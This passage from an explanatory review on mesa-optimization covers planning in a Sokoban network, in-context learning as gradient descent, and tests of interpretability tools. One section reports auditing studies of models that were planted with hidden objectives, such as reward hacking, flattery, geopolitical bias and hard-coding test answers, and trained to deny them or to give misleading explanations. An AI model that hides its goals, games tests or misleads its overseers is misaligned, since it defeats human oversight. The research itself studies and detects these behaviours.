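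They also edited channels to see whether they could make the agent take a different action of their choosing. Editing the channels for box movements succeeded 86.3% of the time, compared with 82.5% for editing with the 2024 probe. Editing the channels for agent movements succeeded 53.2% of the time, compared with 20.7% with the probe. The 53.2% is probably low because those channels control the agent only when it isn't pushing a box, and the test included moves when it was. Editing a few channels that hold only the next action succeeded nearly 100% of the time, but those channels are at the very end of the computation, so editing them would work whether or not the network planned.

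As a harder test of their explanation, the researchers tried to use it to repair the network, which fails on some very large levels because routes fade as they get longer. They multiplied the weights that update and maintain the internal state by 1.2. Routes then extended further, and the network solved zigzag mazes up to 25 × 25 squares, compared with 15 × 15 before. With a larger multiplier, it could get stuck on bad routes.

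The explanation is still incomplete. The researchers could not interpret 21 of the 96 channels, and they don't know how the network decides when to leave one box and move another. Sometimes a small change to an obstacle's shape changes the plan for no apparent reason.

Four more networks, trained with other seeds, developed similar parts. An automated version of the labeling method found 21 to 28 channels for box movements in each, along with channels for near and distant moves and weights that extend routes in both directions. Most of the networks also had the winner-takes-all pattern. This is only a partial replication, because the researchers compared channels and weights but did not repeat the experiments with erased memory or failed routes. The automated method also makes mistakes. Its F1 score for finding the movement channels, which reflects both missed channels and false detections,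 was 73.7% on the network that the researchers had labeled by hand.

### What the network optimizes

To be a mesa-optimizer, the network needs an objective as well as a plan. According to Taufeeque and colleagues, the strength of the path channels serves as the objective. Information about dead ends spreads along a route by changing its strength, and when two routes compete, the stronger one survives. In their slides for the machine learning conference ICLR 2026, *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues call the network a concrete example of a mesa-optimizer, but describe what they found as only "sort of a value function".

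This objective differs from the reward. Every step reduces the reward by 0.1 points, so a network that maximized reward would choose short routes, but the strength of a route doesn't depend on its length. The network usually finds short routes anyway, because routes grow about one square at a time and a short one connects first.

The researchers distinguished the two possibilities by starting the network with a 13-square route and a 7-square route in its memory, each two squares from completion. The network chose the longer one, which had reached the target with a stronger activation. When the longer route needed three more squares and the shorter one two, it chose the shorter. Someone who watched only ordinary games would have concluded that the network's objective favors short routes. The mistake is harmless here, but Hubinger and colleagues were worried about this kind of difference between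 a training objective and a learned one.

Path strength is less clearly an objective in their sense. A route's strength partly reflects whether it leads anywhere, but it also depends on how straight the route is and how far it has come. The same number marks a square as part of the plan and determines whether it stays there, so there is no separate standard to read out and apply to a finished plan. A chess program has such a standard because its evaluation function can score any position, even one the program never considered.

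The team's own 2024 definition of search, which allows a network to evaluate plans with heuristics, is easier to meet. In the level with two equally good routes, the network has competing plans and selects between them, and in the level with the dead end, it drops one route for another. People still call textbook breadth-first search a search, although it doesn't score its paths. It spreads out from the start one step at a time and stops at the first path to reach the goal. By the 2024 definition, the network does search, at least when planning a route for one box.

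The network has not been shown to search through solutions to a whole level. It handles each box separately and has no single representation of the board after several moves, whereas a standard search program considers complete positions. Much of the difficulty of Sokoban comes from boxes getting in each other's way, and nobody can yet explain the order in which the network moves them. A reader who uses "search" only for comparing complete solutions could accept every experiment in the 2025 paper and still agree with the 2024 verdict.

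### What the first study was looking for

Under the looser definition, which the team had adopted, the first verdict looks like a false negative. The researchers had looked for a plan's value in the wrong form. They trained their probes to predict the critic's output, an estimate of future reward that includes a penalty for every step. The strengths that determine the choice between routes don't include that penalty, and they were in the channels from which the team's other probes already read the plan.

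Those other probes may have made the competition between routes harder to see. The researchers trained them to predict the moves the agent eventually made, which never include a rejected route. A probe trained this way learns to filter out the alternatives as far as it can, but someone looking for search would want to see those alternatives.

The comparison with A\* could rule out only a narrow kind of search. A\* expands one complete position at a time, so the number of positions it expands is a reasonable measure of its work. The Sokoban network extends routes for several boxes at once, from both ends, and its time depends largely on how long the routes are. We would therefore expect only a weak relationship between the number of positions A\* expands and the network's time, whether the network searches in this way or doesn't search at all.

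The case still supports only a "possible false negative." The same team made both judgments, and there is no independent way to establish which was right. The team was also openly unsure the first time, and a tally that recorded only "no search" would have left out that uncertainty.

### Networks with less time to think

The 2024 paper also examined two simpler networks. One of them, DRC(1,1), has a single layer and runs it once per move. It was worse at planning far ahead, but its plans were still readable and improved when it had extra time. It also walked in circles to get extra time.

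The other was a ResNet, which passes each position through its layers once and keeps nothing from one move to the next. It has about 3.1 million weights, more than twice as many as the DRC(3,3), and solved 97.9% of the standard test levels and 59.4% of the more difficult ones. A probe could read its plan about as well as the DRC(3,3)'s, and predicted box moves 50 steps ahead with about 80% accuracy. The network built its plan over the early and middle layers, starting over at each move.

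None of the findings about time carried over to the ResNet. It can't use extra steps, because it would only repeat the same calculation, so it gains nothing from walking in circles. A behavioral test based on thinking time would therefore classify the DRC(3,3) as a likely planner and the ResNet as a non-planner, even though both contain plans that extend dozens of moves ahead. Bush and colleagues also report evidence of planning in a ResNet. Taufeeque and colleagues traced how the DRC arrives at its plan, but they warn that a network with a different design may have learned a different algorithm, and nobody has yet traced how a ResNet arrives at its plan.

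## In-context learning as gradient descent

Unlike the chess and Sokoban networks, which choose moves, language models can pick up a task from examples in their input, so they may contain a different sort of learned optimizer. If someone types "sea: mer, bread: pain, water:" into a language model, it will usually continue with "eau", although the prompt never mentions French. This ability is called in-context learning, and it attracted wide attention when GPT-3 showed it in 2020. The weights stay fixed, so any learning must take place in the activations. Several groups have proposed that the network, itself trained by gradient descent, also runs gradient descent in its activations, on a small model of its own.

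Researchers have mostly tested this idea on linear regression, because they can calculate what each candidate algorithm would do at every step and compare the network's numbers with the result.

### One gradient step in one attention layer

In linear regression, each example has an input *x*, which is a list of numbers, and an answer *y*. The aim is to find a list of coefficients *w* for which *w*·*x* comes close to *y*. The dot product *w*·*x* multiplies matching entries and adds the results, so (1, 2)·(3, 4) = 11. For *N* examples, the squared error is

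*L*(*w*) = (1/2*N*) Σ (*w*·*x*<sub>i</sub> − *y*<sub>i</sub>)²

and one step of gradient descent changes the coefficients by

Δ*w* = −(η/*N*) Σ (*w*·*x*<sub>i</sub> − *y*<sub>i</sub>) *x*<sub>i</sub>

where η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. If the coefficients start at zero, the terms *w*·*x*<sub>i</sub> vanish and the first step gives *w* = (η/*N*) Σ *y*<sub>i</sub> *x*<sub>i</sub>. For a new input *x*<sub>q</sub>, the prediction is then

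*w*·*x*<sub>q</sub> = (η/*N*) Σ *y*<sub>i</sub> (*x*<sub>i</sub>·*x*<sub>q</sub>)

An attention layer in a transformer can calculate exactly this. For each token, the layer computes three lists of numbers, called a query, a key and a value. To update a token, it takes the dot product of that token's query with the key of each token it can draw on, then adds up the values, each weighted by its result. Standard attention first applies the softmax function, which turns the dot products into positive weights that sum to one. Linear attention omits the softmax. It produces the formula above if the keys are the inputs *x*<sub>i</sub>, the values are the answers *y*<sub>i</sub>, the query is *x*<sub>q</sub> and the layer scales its output by η/*N*.

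Suppose the prompt contains two examples, the input (1, 0) with the answer 2 and the input (0, 1) with the answer −1. The query is (1, 1) and η = 1. One gradient step gives *w* = ½[2 × (1, 0) − 1 × (0, 1)] = (1, −0.5), so the prediction is 0.5. The attention layer gets the same result without calculating *w*, by computing ½[2 × 1 + (−1) × 1] = 0.5.

A second layer can take the second step, but only if the first layer also subtracts from each answer the part that the new coefficients already predict, which leaves 1 and −0.5. The second layer applies the same formula to these remainders, gets ½[1 − 0.5] = 0.25, and adds it to the earlier prediction to make 0.75. Every further layer halves the remaining error, so the predictions approach 1. This is the least-squares answer, given by the coefficients (2, −1), which fit both examples exactly.

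### Other descriptions of the same calculation

The one-step formula can also be explained without gradients. The dot product *x*<sub>i</sub>·*x*<sub>q</sub> roughly measures how similar an old input is to the new one, so the formula adds up stored answers, giving more weight to those from similar cases. An estate agent does much the same when pricing a house from similar recent sales, and few people would call that an optimization algorithm.

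A statistician could arrive at 0.5 in yet another way. Suppose she expects each coefficient to be near zero, with a variance of 1, and thinks the answers contain noise with the same variance. By Bayes' rule, her best estimate after seeing the two examples is (1, −0.5), the same as after one gradient step. (With other inputs the two could differ.)

With only one layer, gradient descent and a weighted sum of stored answers are the same calculation, so no experiment could distinguish them. They can give different results when there are more layers. If the prompt contains the first example twice, the weighted sum counts its answer twice, and one step gives the coefficients (4/3, −1/3). Further gradient steps use the remaining errors, so they correct the double counting and approach (2, −1) again. Evidence from networks with several layers is therefore more informative.

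### What training finds on regression problems

Weights that make a transformer carry out a learning method are fairly easy to construct. Von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, wrote down weights that make a linear attention layer perform one gradient step. Others have done the same for quite different methods. *Transformers as Statisticians* (2023) constructs transformers that approximate ridge regression, a version of least squares that keeps the coefficients small. Giannou, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *How Well Can Transformers Emulate In-context Newton's Method?*, gave a construction for a faster method on a classification problem. A trained network can't be using all of these methods at once, so the existence of such weights is little reason to think that it uses any particular one.

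Von Oswald and colleagues therefore also checked which weights training produces. They trained a single linear attention layer on a stream of new regression problems, each with ten examples and random coefficients, and compared it with their handwritten layer. The two layers made almost the same predictions on 10,000 further problems. Their weights were also visibly similar after the researchers corrected for a difference in scale that doesn't affect the output, and a layer with the average of the two sets of weights performed just as well. When the researchers enlarged the inputs beyond the training range, both layers got worse in the same way. They also applied the trained layer fifty times in a row, with each update reduced by a quarter, and the error kept falling just as it did for repeated gradient steps.

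This is much stronger evidence than similar behavior alone, but a single linear attention layer can't learn much else. Its output is always a sum of products like those in the formula, so training mainly has to find which entries to multiply and what scale to use. *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression* (Fu, Chen and colleagues, 2023) cites a proof that one gradient step is an optimal solution for such a layer.

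Networks with several linear attention layers outperformed the same number of ordinary gradient steps. Von Oswald and colleagues could match them with a variant they called GD++, which also transforms the inputs at each step to correct for directions in which the error falls too slowly or too quickly. When the network applied the same layer twice, GD++ needed one extra adjustable number, and the researchers could again average the trained and handwritten weights without increasing the error. With five separate layers, it needed ten extra numbers, and averaging the weights increased the error. Ten is very few compared with the number of weights in the network, but the researchers chose GD++ after seeing that ordinary gradient descent didn't fit.

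Standard softmax attention matched gradient descent less closely. The handwritten layer also needs each input and its answer in the same token, whereas a normal prompt puts them in separate tokens. When the researchers used separate tokens, a two-layer network seemed to use its first layer to copy each answer next to its input and its second layer to take one gradient step. This network took about ten times as long to train.

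### Learning from next-token prediction

These networks learned to solve regression problems because people trained them to do so. Language models learn by predicting the next token, and von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues (2023), including much of the same group, tried a simplified version of that task in *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers*. They generated sequences in which a fixed rule turns each list of numbers into the next. They drew a new rule at random for every sequence, so a network could not memorize the rules and had to estimate each one from the sequence so far. Any two neighboring lists can serve as an example, with the earlier one as the input and the later one as the answer.

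A single linear attention layer again learned one gradient step almost exactly. In a six-layer network, the researchers replaced the 3,200 weights behind each attention head with a formula with 16 adjustable numbers and lost almost no accuracy. The formula was hard to interpret, so they then used probes.

In both linear networks and standard transformers, probes predicted the next item better from later layers, as expected if the network improves an internal solution from layer to layer. But almost any network that works out its answer gradually would show the same pattern. The other probe is more convincing. The proposed algorithm first transforms the current item to allow for how the earlier items are spread out, then takes a gradient step. Probes could read this transformed item more accurately from later layers and with more of the sequence available. A procedure that only looked up similar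 past items would have no obvious use for it. Still, these probes don't show that the network uses the information.

The main competing explanation at the time involved induction heads, which are attention heads that find earlier items similar to the current one and predict whatever followed them. They rely on softmax to pick out the closest matches. Von Oswald and colleagues replaced the softmax attention in individual layers with linear attention trained to imitate it. For items with many dimensions, this made little difference except in the first layer, which has to copy neighboring items into one token. So the later layers were probably not picking out close matches. Predicting from close matches also gets much worse as the number of dimensions grows, because such matches become rare, while least squares is hardly affected.

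Transformers with three and seven layers also made about the same errors as three and seven steps of the proposed algorithm, respectively. The researchers had tuned those steps to predict well, not to match the transformer, which makes the agreement more impressive. They called the result a toy model of mesa-optimization and said more work was needed outside their controlled setting.

### When training arrives somewhere else

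In *On Mesa-Optimization in Autoregressively Trained Transformers* (2024), Zheng, Huang and colleagues analyze a single linear attention layer trained to predict sequences. Each sequence starts with a list of complex numbers, and at every step each number rotates by its own fixed angle and keeps its magnitude. They prove that training leads the layer to perform exactly one step of gradient descent if the sequence's starting values meet a certain condition and the layer's weights start in a suitable pattern. Starting values drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean zero meet the condition.

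The resulting network can still be bad at its task. In a long sequence, one gradient step predicts the correct next value of an entry multiplied by *ca*², where *a* is the entry's starting size and *c* is the step size learned in training. The prediction is right only if *a*² = 1/*c*. Training minimizes the average of *a*²(1 − *ca*²)², which is smallest when *c* equals the average of *a*⁴ divided by the average of *a*⁶. For a standard normal distribution, these averages are 3 and 15, so *c* = 1/5. Since *a*² averages 1, the predictions average a fifth of the correct value. Rare large starting values dominate the training error and push the step size far below the right value for a typical sequence.

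This network carries out one gradient step exactly, but an observer who judged it by its results would probably say that it had learned no useful algorithm.

Zheng and colleagues also studied sequences that all start with a list of ones, which breaks their condition. They proved that training on these sequences does not lead to ordinary gradient descent. In simulations, the network seemed to learn a preconditioned version, which adjusts the step differently in different directions. Whether training finds gradient descent therefore depends on the data, even in one of the simplest cases. The proofs cover only a single linear layer, not deeper networks.

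### Newton's method and closed formulas

Gradient descent can be slow, and a 12-layer network can't take many steps. Fu and colleagues argue that transformers learn a faster algorithm. They trained a standard 12-layer transformer on regression problems with 20 coefficients and up to 40 examples. For each layer, they trained a new output stage to show what the network would predict at that point. Then, for each known algorithm, they found the number of steps that produced errors most similar to the layer's.

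The best match was iterative Newton's method, which repeatedly improves an estimate of the inverse matrix in the least-squares formula. In the worked example above, gradient descent predicts 0.5, 0.75, 0.875 and 0.9375 in its first four steps. Newton's method, starting from the same first prediction, gives 0.5, 0.75, 0.9375 and 0.996. Gradient descent halves the error at each step, while Newton's method squares it. Between layers 3 and 9, each layer of the transformer made about as much progress as three Newton steps, and some layers made as much as hundreds of gradient descent steps.

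Fu and colleagues then made the problems harder by giving the inputs 100 times as much variance in some directions as in others. Gradient descent needed about 2,000 steps, but the transformer still did about as well as 21 steps of Newton's method. This is good evidence that the network wasn't using ordinary gradient descent.

This result is weaker evidence for Newton's method itself. Fu and colleagues compared predictions, not weights, and BFGS, another fast method, showed a similar pattern. They claim only that the network approximates some second-order method, one that accounts for how the slope of the error changes. Their handwritten transformer takes one Newton step per layer, but the trained one made three steps' worth of progress per layer, so training must have found something else. They also mention later work in which a variant of gradient descent mimicked Newton's method and matched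 its speed. Since GD++ also corrects for curvature, the two sides are closer than the names of their algorithms suggest. Both think the network improves a solution step by step, but they disagree about how much each step improves it.

*Towards Learning High-Precision Least Squares Algorithms with Sequence Models* (2025) tested a 12-layer transformer on regression problems whose answers came from a different distribution than in training. Gradient descent should work equally well on such problems, because doubling every answer in the worked example also doubles every prediction. The transformer's accuracy fell sharply, which suggests that it had learned a good approximation for the range of problems in its training rather than a general algorithm such as gradient descent. A different kind of network, applied repeatedly, had 10,000 times less error on the unfamiliar problems.

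*In-context learning of closed form solution to simple linear regression task* (2026) describes a small transformer that mostly computes its answer with a formula. For a single input variable, the least-squares slope is one number divided by another. Attention can add and multiply, but division is harder. The network seems to divide by using layer normalization, a standard component that divides a list of numbers by a measure of their spread. Most transformers may not do this, since the training included a penalty that favors weights near zero and the network also used some other mechanism to improve the fit. If the paper is right about this network, though, it finds the slope without repeated steps or search.

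Bayesian accounts of in-context learning can be compatible with the gradient descent account. Von Oswald and colleagues say that the algorithm in their sequence networks is the correct Bayesian calculation for the way they generated the data. Bayes' rule specifies which answer is best given certain assumptions, while gradient descent and Newton's method are ways to calculate an answer. A network could therefore give Bayesian answers using either method or a different one.

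### Ordinary language models

None of these experiments involves a language model trained on ordinary text. *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?* (Shen, Mishra and Khashabi, 2024) objects that people had been treating two claims as one. Even if some transformer weights perform gradient descent on a given task, and training on that task can produce them, it doesn't follow that a model trained to predict text learns from examples in the same way.

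One of their arguments is about the order of the examples. Ordinary gradient descent uses the average error over all examples, so the order makes no difference. In the worked example, swapping the two examples still gives 0.5. But language models' answers often change when the examples in the prompt are reordered. The researchers tested eight examples in ten different orders. The outputs of LLaMA-7B, a language model from 2023, varied more than those of copies fine-tuned on the same examples, even when the fine-tuning method was sensitive to order.

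That rules out standard gradient descent on the whole set of examples, but not something close to it. In most language models, a token can receive information only from earlier tokens, so the model can't use the last example when it processes the first. Von Oswald and colleagues had pointed out that with this restriction, a stack of one-step layers performs a biased version of several gradient steps. That version could depend on the order of the examples.

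Shen and colleagues also observe that the handwritten weights are almost all zeros, more than 99.99% in some matrices at LLaMA's size, whereas the real model has far fewer weights near zero. This argument is weaker because only certain products of the matrices affect the result, so one can rewrite the matrices with few zeros without changing the calculation. A real model might also use a few of its attention heads for gradient descent and the rest for other things.

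Their most direct test compared LLaMA-7B, given examples in its prompt, with copies fine-tuned on the same examples, using news articles, film reviews and two tasks about what follows from a sentence. The two methods' ten most probable next tokens overlapped less than those from two prompts with the same examples in different orders. Fine-tuning also needed more examples. The fine-tuned copies classified 42% of the news articles correctly after training on eight examples and 69% after training on 512.

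The comparison is a fair test of the claim that in-context learning is equivalent to fine-tuning the whole model, which Dai and colleagues suggested in 2023. It is a less fair test of the idea that gradient descent adjusts a small model hidden in the activations. Shen and colleagues tried to test the second idea by fine-tuning part of one layer at a time, but they could not check every part of the network and acknowledge that they might have missed the right one. They concluded that the equivalence remains an open hypothesis.

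They suggest that the model may recognize the task and then use what it already knows. This seems right for the French example, because nobody could learn the word for water from the words for sea and bread. The model can only have used the examples to select among its existing abilities. In *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models*, Anwar, Saparov and colleagues (2024) argue in effect that task recognition explains only part of in-context learning. Models can also improve from feedback during a conversation and learn several tasks in turn. Anwar and colleagues consider it settled that transformers can solve simple learning problems by mesa-optimization, but unknown whether training on language makes them do so.

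More recent work has not changed this much. *Learning without training* (2025) still describes implicit gradient descent as a prominent hypothesis, and notes that most studies of standard transformers use prompts of input-output pairs. *When Context Sticks* (2026) assumes that the transformer is a learned optimizer and studies what happens when the examples suddenly change, so its results aren't independent evidence for that assumption. Kaneko and Baldwin (2026), in *In-Context Learning as Implicit Policy Gradient*, consider prompts containing a model's earlier attempts and their scores, which can help the model do better next time. They prove that attention can combine the attempts in a way that resembles policy gradient, a reinforcement learning method that makes well-rewarded actions more likely. The match is exact only in a simplified model, and the proof, like the earlier handwritten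 weights, mainly shows what attention can do.

The best evidence of a learning algorithm inside a large language model comes from a different kind of task, in which the model can learn from rewards described in the prompt. Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models*, gave Llama 3 70B three simple tasks of this kind. Like the model-free chooser in the two-step task, a learner can solve these tasks by correcting its estimate of each action's reward after every step. The difference between the old estimate and the one implied by the latest step is called the temporal-difference error.

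The researchers broke the model's activations down into simpler features and found some that closely followed these errors. When they altered these features, the model's later error signals and reward estimates changed in ways that showed it was using the features. The model had been trained only to predict the next token. These interventions give the study an advantage over the regression work with probes. However, the study covers one model and a few simple tasks, and it doesn't show that the model uses gradient descent on regression problems, let alone when it translates words. None of the work described here reports a comparable result for gradient descent, which would require identifying the intermediate errors of a particular calculation inside an ordinary language model and showing that changing them changes the answer as predicted.

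### Fitting coefficients and making plans

A transformer that runs many steps of gradient descent on the examples in its prompt would probably count as a learned optimizer under the 2019 definition. The options are the possible coefficients, the objective is the squared error, and the layers search for coefficients with a lower error. The objective is arguably explicit even though the handwritten network never calculates the squared error or stores the coefficients, because the network keeps track of the difference between each answer and the current prediction, and the squared error is made up of these differences.

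The claim is weaker for a network that takes only one step, since it never refines its first estimate. A network that uses a closed formula doesn't search at all.

Flint's definition requires a system to recover from disturbances, and the handwritten transformer does this much less well than ordinary gradient descent, even though it performs the same calculation. If someone changed the coefficients halfway through gradient descent, later steps would correct the change. The transformer, however, keeps a running prediction for the query and only adds to it. If someone changed that prediction from 0.5 to 0.9 after the first layer of the worked example, the second layer would still add 0.25, and no later layer would remove the error. The network would recover only if someone also changed the remainders for all the examples to match.

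Even a clear case would be very different from the human planner that made evolution seem relevant. A person planning a journey compares actions by their consequences, whereas a regression solver compares coefficients by how well they fit numbers already in the prompt, then outputs a prediction. The solver needs no model of its output's effects and no preference about anything outside the prompt, which is roughly why the 2025 paper on the Sokoban network declined to call such transformers agentic. Llama's reward estimates are a little closer to human planning because they concern the consequences of actions, but they resemble the slot-machine controller more than a system that plans a route.

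Regression solvers shouldn't be counted together with planners. When a single linear attention layer is trained on suitable data, nearly every run should produce a network that implements a gradient step, so a success rate close to 100% would be almost no evidence of how often training produces a network that plans.

The regression work is more relevant to the worry that a learned objective might stop matching the intended one. The sequence networks of von Oswald and colleagues had learned to treat every pair of neighboring items as an example. When given ordinary regression problems, with alternating inputs and answers, the networks also paired each answer with the next, unrelated input. A prompt with ten examples therefore also contained nine false ones. The networks' predictions got worse with the first few examples, then improved, but never became as good as they could have been. Training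 a special token to put between the examples largely fixed the problem. The networks were still fitting data competently, but they were fitting the kind of pairs that had mattered in training, which now included the false examples.

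## How often the tools err when the answer is known

The researchers who studied Leela, the Sokoban network and in-context learning could not check their explanations against a known answer. To measure an interpretability tool's sensitivity and specificity, researchers have to build networks whose contents they know and test the tool on them. Several groups have done this, but their networks almost never contained an optimizer.

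### Networks made from a program

The most literal approach uses a tool called Tracr, which takes a short program and calculates weights that make a transformer run it. The resulting networks look very little like trained ones, because most of their weights and activations are zero and each network uses only a small part of its capacity. An interpretability tool could therefore do well on them and still fail on an ordinary network.

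In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) therefore trained more realistic networks to run known programs. They assigned each intermediate value in a program to a part of the network. During training, they replaced a value in the program with its value for a different input, made the corresponding replacement in the network, and adjusted the weights until the network's output matched the program's.

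In an earlier version of this method, the assigned parts could respond correctly to every replacement while other parts of the network also influenced the answer. Gupta and colleagues found this influence in networks trained with that version, and removed it by also patching the unassigned parts and penalizing any change in the output. Ordinary interpretability research has the same problem, because someone who patches only the parts named in a hypothesis could confirm it perfectly and still miss much of the computation.

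The collection contains 86 small networks, and Gupta and colleagues used 16 of the first ones to compare five methods for finding a circuit, the set of connections that performs the network's task. They scored each method by how reliably it ranked connections inside the circuit above those outside it, a measure that counts both misses and false alarms. A method called ACDC, which tests connections by patching them, beat subnetwork probing, which uses gradients to learn which parts a network can do without. A randomly chosen ACDC score would be higher than a randomly chosen subnetwork probing score about 74% of the time. An earlier comparison had found no clear difference. However, the ranking may depend on how the researchers made the networks. They suspect that training the networks to perfection left them with very small gradients, which would disadvantage some of the gradient-based methods.

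These scores measure how well a method finds the connections that run a program, not whether anyone could then recognize the program as a search.

### Networks with planning built in

A more direct test would start with networks designed to plan, such as TreeQN, which Hubinger and colleagues cite as an example of a network with built-in tree search. Value iteration networks, another such design, repeatedly update the value of each place on a map from the values of its neighbors. Researchers could run their usual tools on these networks and count how often the tools detected the planning.

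Nobody appears to have done so, or to have measured how often interpretability tools detect any deliberately planted search. The tools' sensitivity to learned optimizers is therefore unknown.

Building a tree into a network doesn't guarantee that the trained network will use it to search. The network might learn to put the right answer into the first step and ignore the branches, much as unassigned parts of the networks in the earlier training method did some of the computation. To measure specificity, researchers would also need networks that make similar choices without searching. They could train an ordinary network to copy TreeQN's choices, but learning to copy a search might produce look-ahead, as it may have done in Leela.

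The nearest thing to a test case is a two-layer transformer that Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2024) trained in *Mechanistically Interpreting a Transformer-based 2-SAT Solver* to decide whether a formula such as "(*a* or *b*) and (*b* or not *c*)" can be true. Each formula had ten clauses and at most five variables, so there were at most 2<sup>5</sup> = 32 ways to assign true and false. The network answered correctly 99.76% of the time. They concluded that its first layer reads the clauses and its second tests the possible assignments.

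They checked this by comparing each stage of the network with the matching step of their proposed program, and by substituting those steps for parts of the network to see how often the answer changed. They also let errors accumulate from step to step, because an explanation can be nearly right at every step and still be badly wrong overall. If they are right, the network runs a kind of exhaustive search, though it outputs only "yes" or "no", not a best assignment. But the algorithm came from training and nobody had built it in deliberately, so again there was no known answer to check the explanation against.

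### Hidden behaviors and hidden rules

Most known-answer tests on language models are auditing games, in which one group plants something in a model and another tries to find it. In a 2025 game organized by Marks and colleagues, human teams investigated a model with a hidden objective of reward hacking, which means getting high scores by exploiting flaws in the scoring. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found it. With so few teams, the 95% confidence interval for the true success rate runs from about 20% to 99%. The game also covered only part of the 2019 definition of an optimizer, because the teams were looking for the model's objective and not for an internal search through ways of achieving it.

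Human players are scarce and can't play the same game twice, so Sheshadri and colleagues used an AI agent as the investigator. They gave each of 56 language models one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as flattering users or subtly favoring Russia's geopolitical interests, and trained each model not to admit to it. The investigator could chat with a model and use one other tool. It then made ten guesses and succeeded if any was right.

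With chat alone, the investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool, which had another model write many openings for the target model to continue, raised this to 58.0%. The average success rate across tools was 22.2% on the hardest group of models, which had learned their behaviors from example conversations and received the stronger training against confessing. Tools that read or change activations raised the success rate on the easiest group from 40.2% to 46.9% on average, but slightly lowered it on the models with the stronger training against confessing.

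Some of the misses were the investigator's fault. One behavior was cheating on impossible programming problems by hard-coding the answers needed to pass the tests. A sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations into simpler features, picked out features for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the investigator kept asking generic questions about code.

All 56 models had something planted in them, so these rates estimate sensitivity. They don't measure how often the investigator would wrongly flag a model with nothing planted in it. An investigator with ten guesses can be wrong nine times and still succeed, so false alarms could well be common. One tool altered activations to make models more honest, but the altered models often reported faults they didn't have. The investigator then followed false leads, and its success rate with this tool was only 22.3%.

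Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Pando*, planted simple rules instead. They trained 720 copies of a small language model to answer a yes-or-no question, such as whether to buy a car, from ten facts. Each copy followed its own decision tree, which used one to four of the facts. An investigator saw ten of a model's answers and the output of one tool, and had to predict the other 90 answers. Some models had been trained to explain their rule honestly, and others to give a confident explanation based on irrelevant facts. The rest had no training in explaining themselves.

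| Extra information for the investigator | Models not trained to explain | Honest explanations | Misleading explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| The model's own explanation | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| Relevance patching | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3% | 70.7% | 75.5% |

Relevance patching, which uses gradients to estimate how much each fact affects the answer, was the only tool in the table that clearly helped with all three kinds of model. When the models' answers about their own behavior were honest, asking them worked even better. A test that allows such questions can therefore make an interpretability tool look useful when it has added nothing.

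Zhong and colleagues also found that the other tools did badly because their scores depended largely on which facts were in the input, whether or not the model used them. Relevance patching would score a fact the model used above one it didn't at least 79% of the time. For sparse autoencoder features the figure was about 50%, no better than guessing. This is a serious failure on an easy problem. But a decision tree is itself a heuristic, so a tool that is bad at finding decision trees might be better or worse at finding search.

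Success rates on one kind of planted behavior don't predict success on another very well. *How to train your model organism* (2026) describes audits of 163 models with planted biases. All three interpretability tools helped the auditor find racial biases, but one of them, steering, lowered the recovery of age biases by 0.21. Auditors without such tools did best on models that mentioned the bias in their responses. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) points out that researchers usually plant behaviors with brief, narrow training, and that it is unclear whether the results carry over to behaviors that arise naturally.

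### Information that a model has but doesn't use

The best-understood false positives come from probes. A language model writing a rhyming couplet might choose its rhyme before starting the second line, or only when it reaches the end. *Where's the Plan?* tested three model families, and in all of them a probe could predict the coming rhyme from the activations at the line break. But it found only one model, Gemma-3-27B, that relied on this information. The others, including Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters and Llama 3 models with up to 70 billion, kept drawing on the last word of the first line as they wrote the second. Someone who used only probes would have wrongly concluded that all three families plan the rhyme at the line break.

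The probes' success is unsurprising. If the first line ends with "grab it", the second will quite likely end with "rabbit" or "habit", so activations that record how the first line ended are enough to predict the rhyme, even if the model hasn't chosen one. Palumbo and colleagues warn that a probe may also learn to compute a feature itself from accidental correlations, so that its success depends more on its own training than on the network's.

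### Fitting any algorithm to any network

Researchers usually use patching to find out what a network uses to produce its output. To test whether a network runs a particular algorithm, they match the algorithm's intermediate values to parts of the network's activations. They then replace one of the algorithm's values with its value for another input, make the same replacement in the network, and check whether both give the same output. If the outputs match for every replacement they try, they call the algorithm a causal abstraction of the network.

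This test is much stricter than probing, but it depends on how researchers match the algorithm's values to the network's activations. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if the matching can be arbitrarily complicated, practically any algorithm that gives the right outputs will pass the test on any network that does the same task.

Suppose a chess network uses only heuristics, but someone claims that it runs a search and stores the opponent's best reply along the way. The proof assumes that the network and the search program choose the same moves, that different positions always produce different activations, and that at every layer some activations lead to each possible move. The person making the claim can then use an enormous table that matches each set of activations to its position and to the reply a real search program would have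 found.

To test the claim, a researcher replaces that reply with the one from another position. The table then maps the altered list back to activations that make the later layers output the move the search program would have chosen after the same change. The network passes the test, although whoever filled in the table did all of the searching. For algorithms with several steps, the proof repeats this construction layer by layer, each time keeping enough extra information about the input to fill in the next part of the table.

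Such a table would be impossibly large for chess, but Sutter and colleagues found that a small auxiliary network could learn a good enough matching for a simpler task. In that task, a language model reads that Juana and Kristi found a mango and that Kristi gave it to someone, and has to supply the name "Juana". The proposed algorithm tracks the order of the names. With a flexible matching, language models with random weights agreed with this algorithm in 100% of tests, even though they couldn't do the task.

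The usual reply is to allow only simple matchings, normally linear ones, in which each value corresponds to weighted sums of activations. A linear matching is too simple to contain the table. In a model with 410 million parameters, the linear matching became nearly perfect only by the end of training, and its accuracy rose roughly as the model got better at the task. Sutter and colleagues found this suggestive but could not formally justify allowing only linear matchings, and the linear matching was sometimes more accurate than the model itself.

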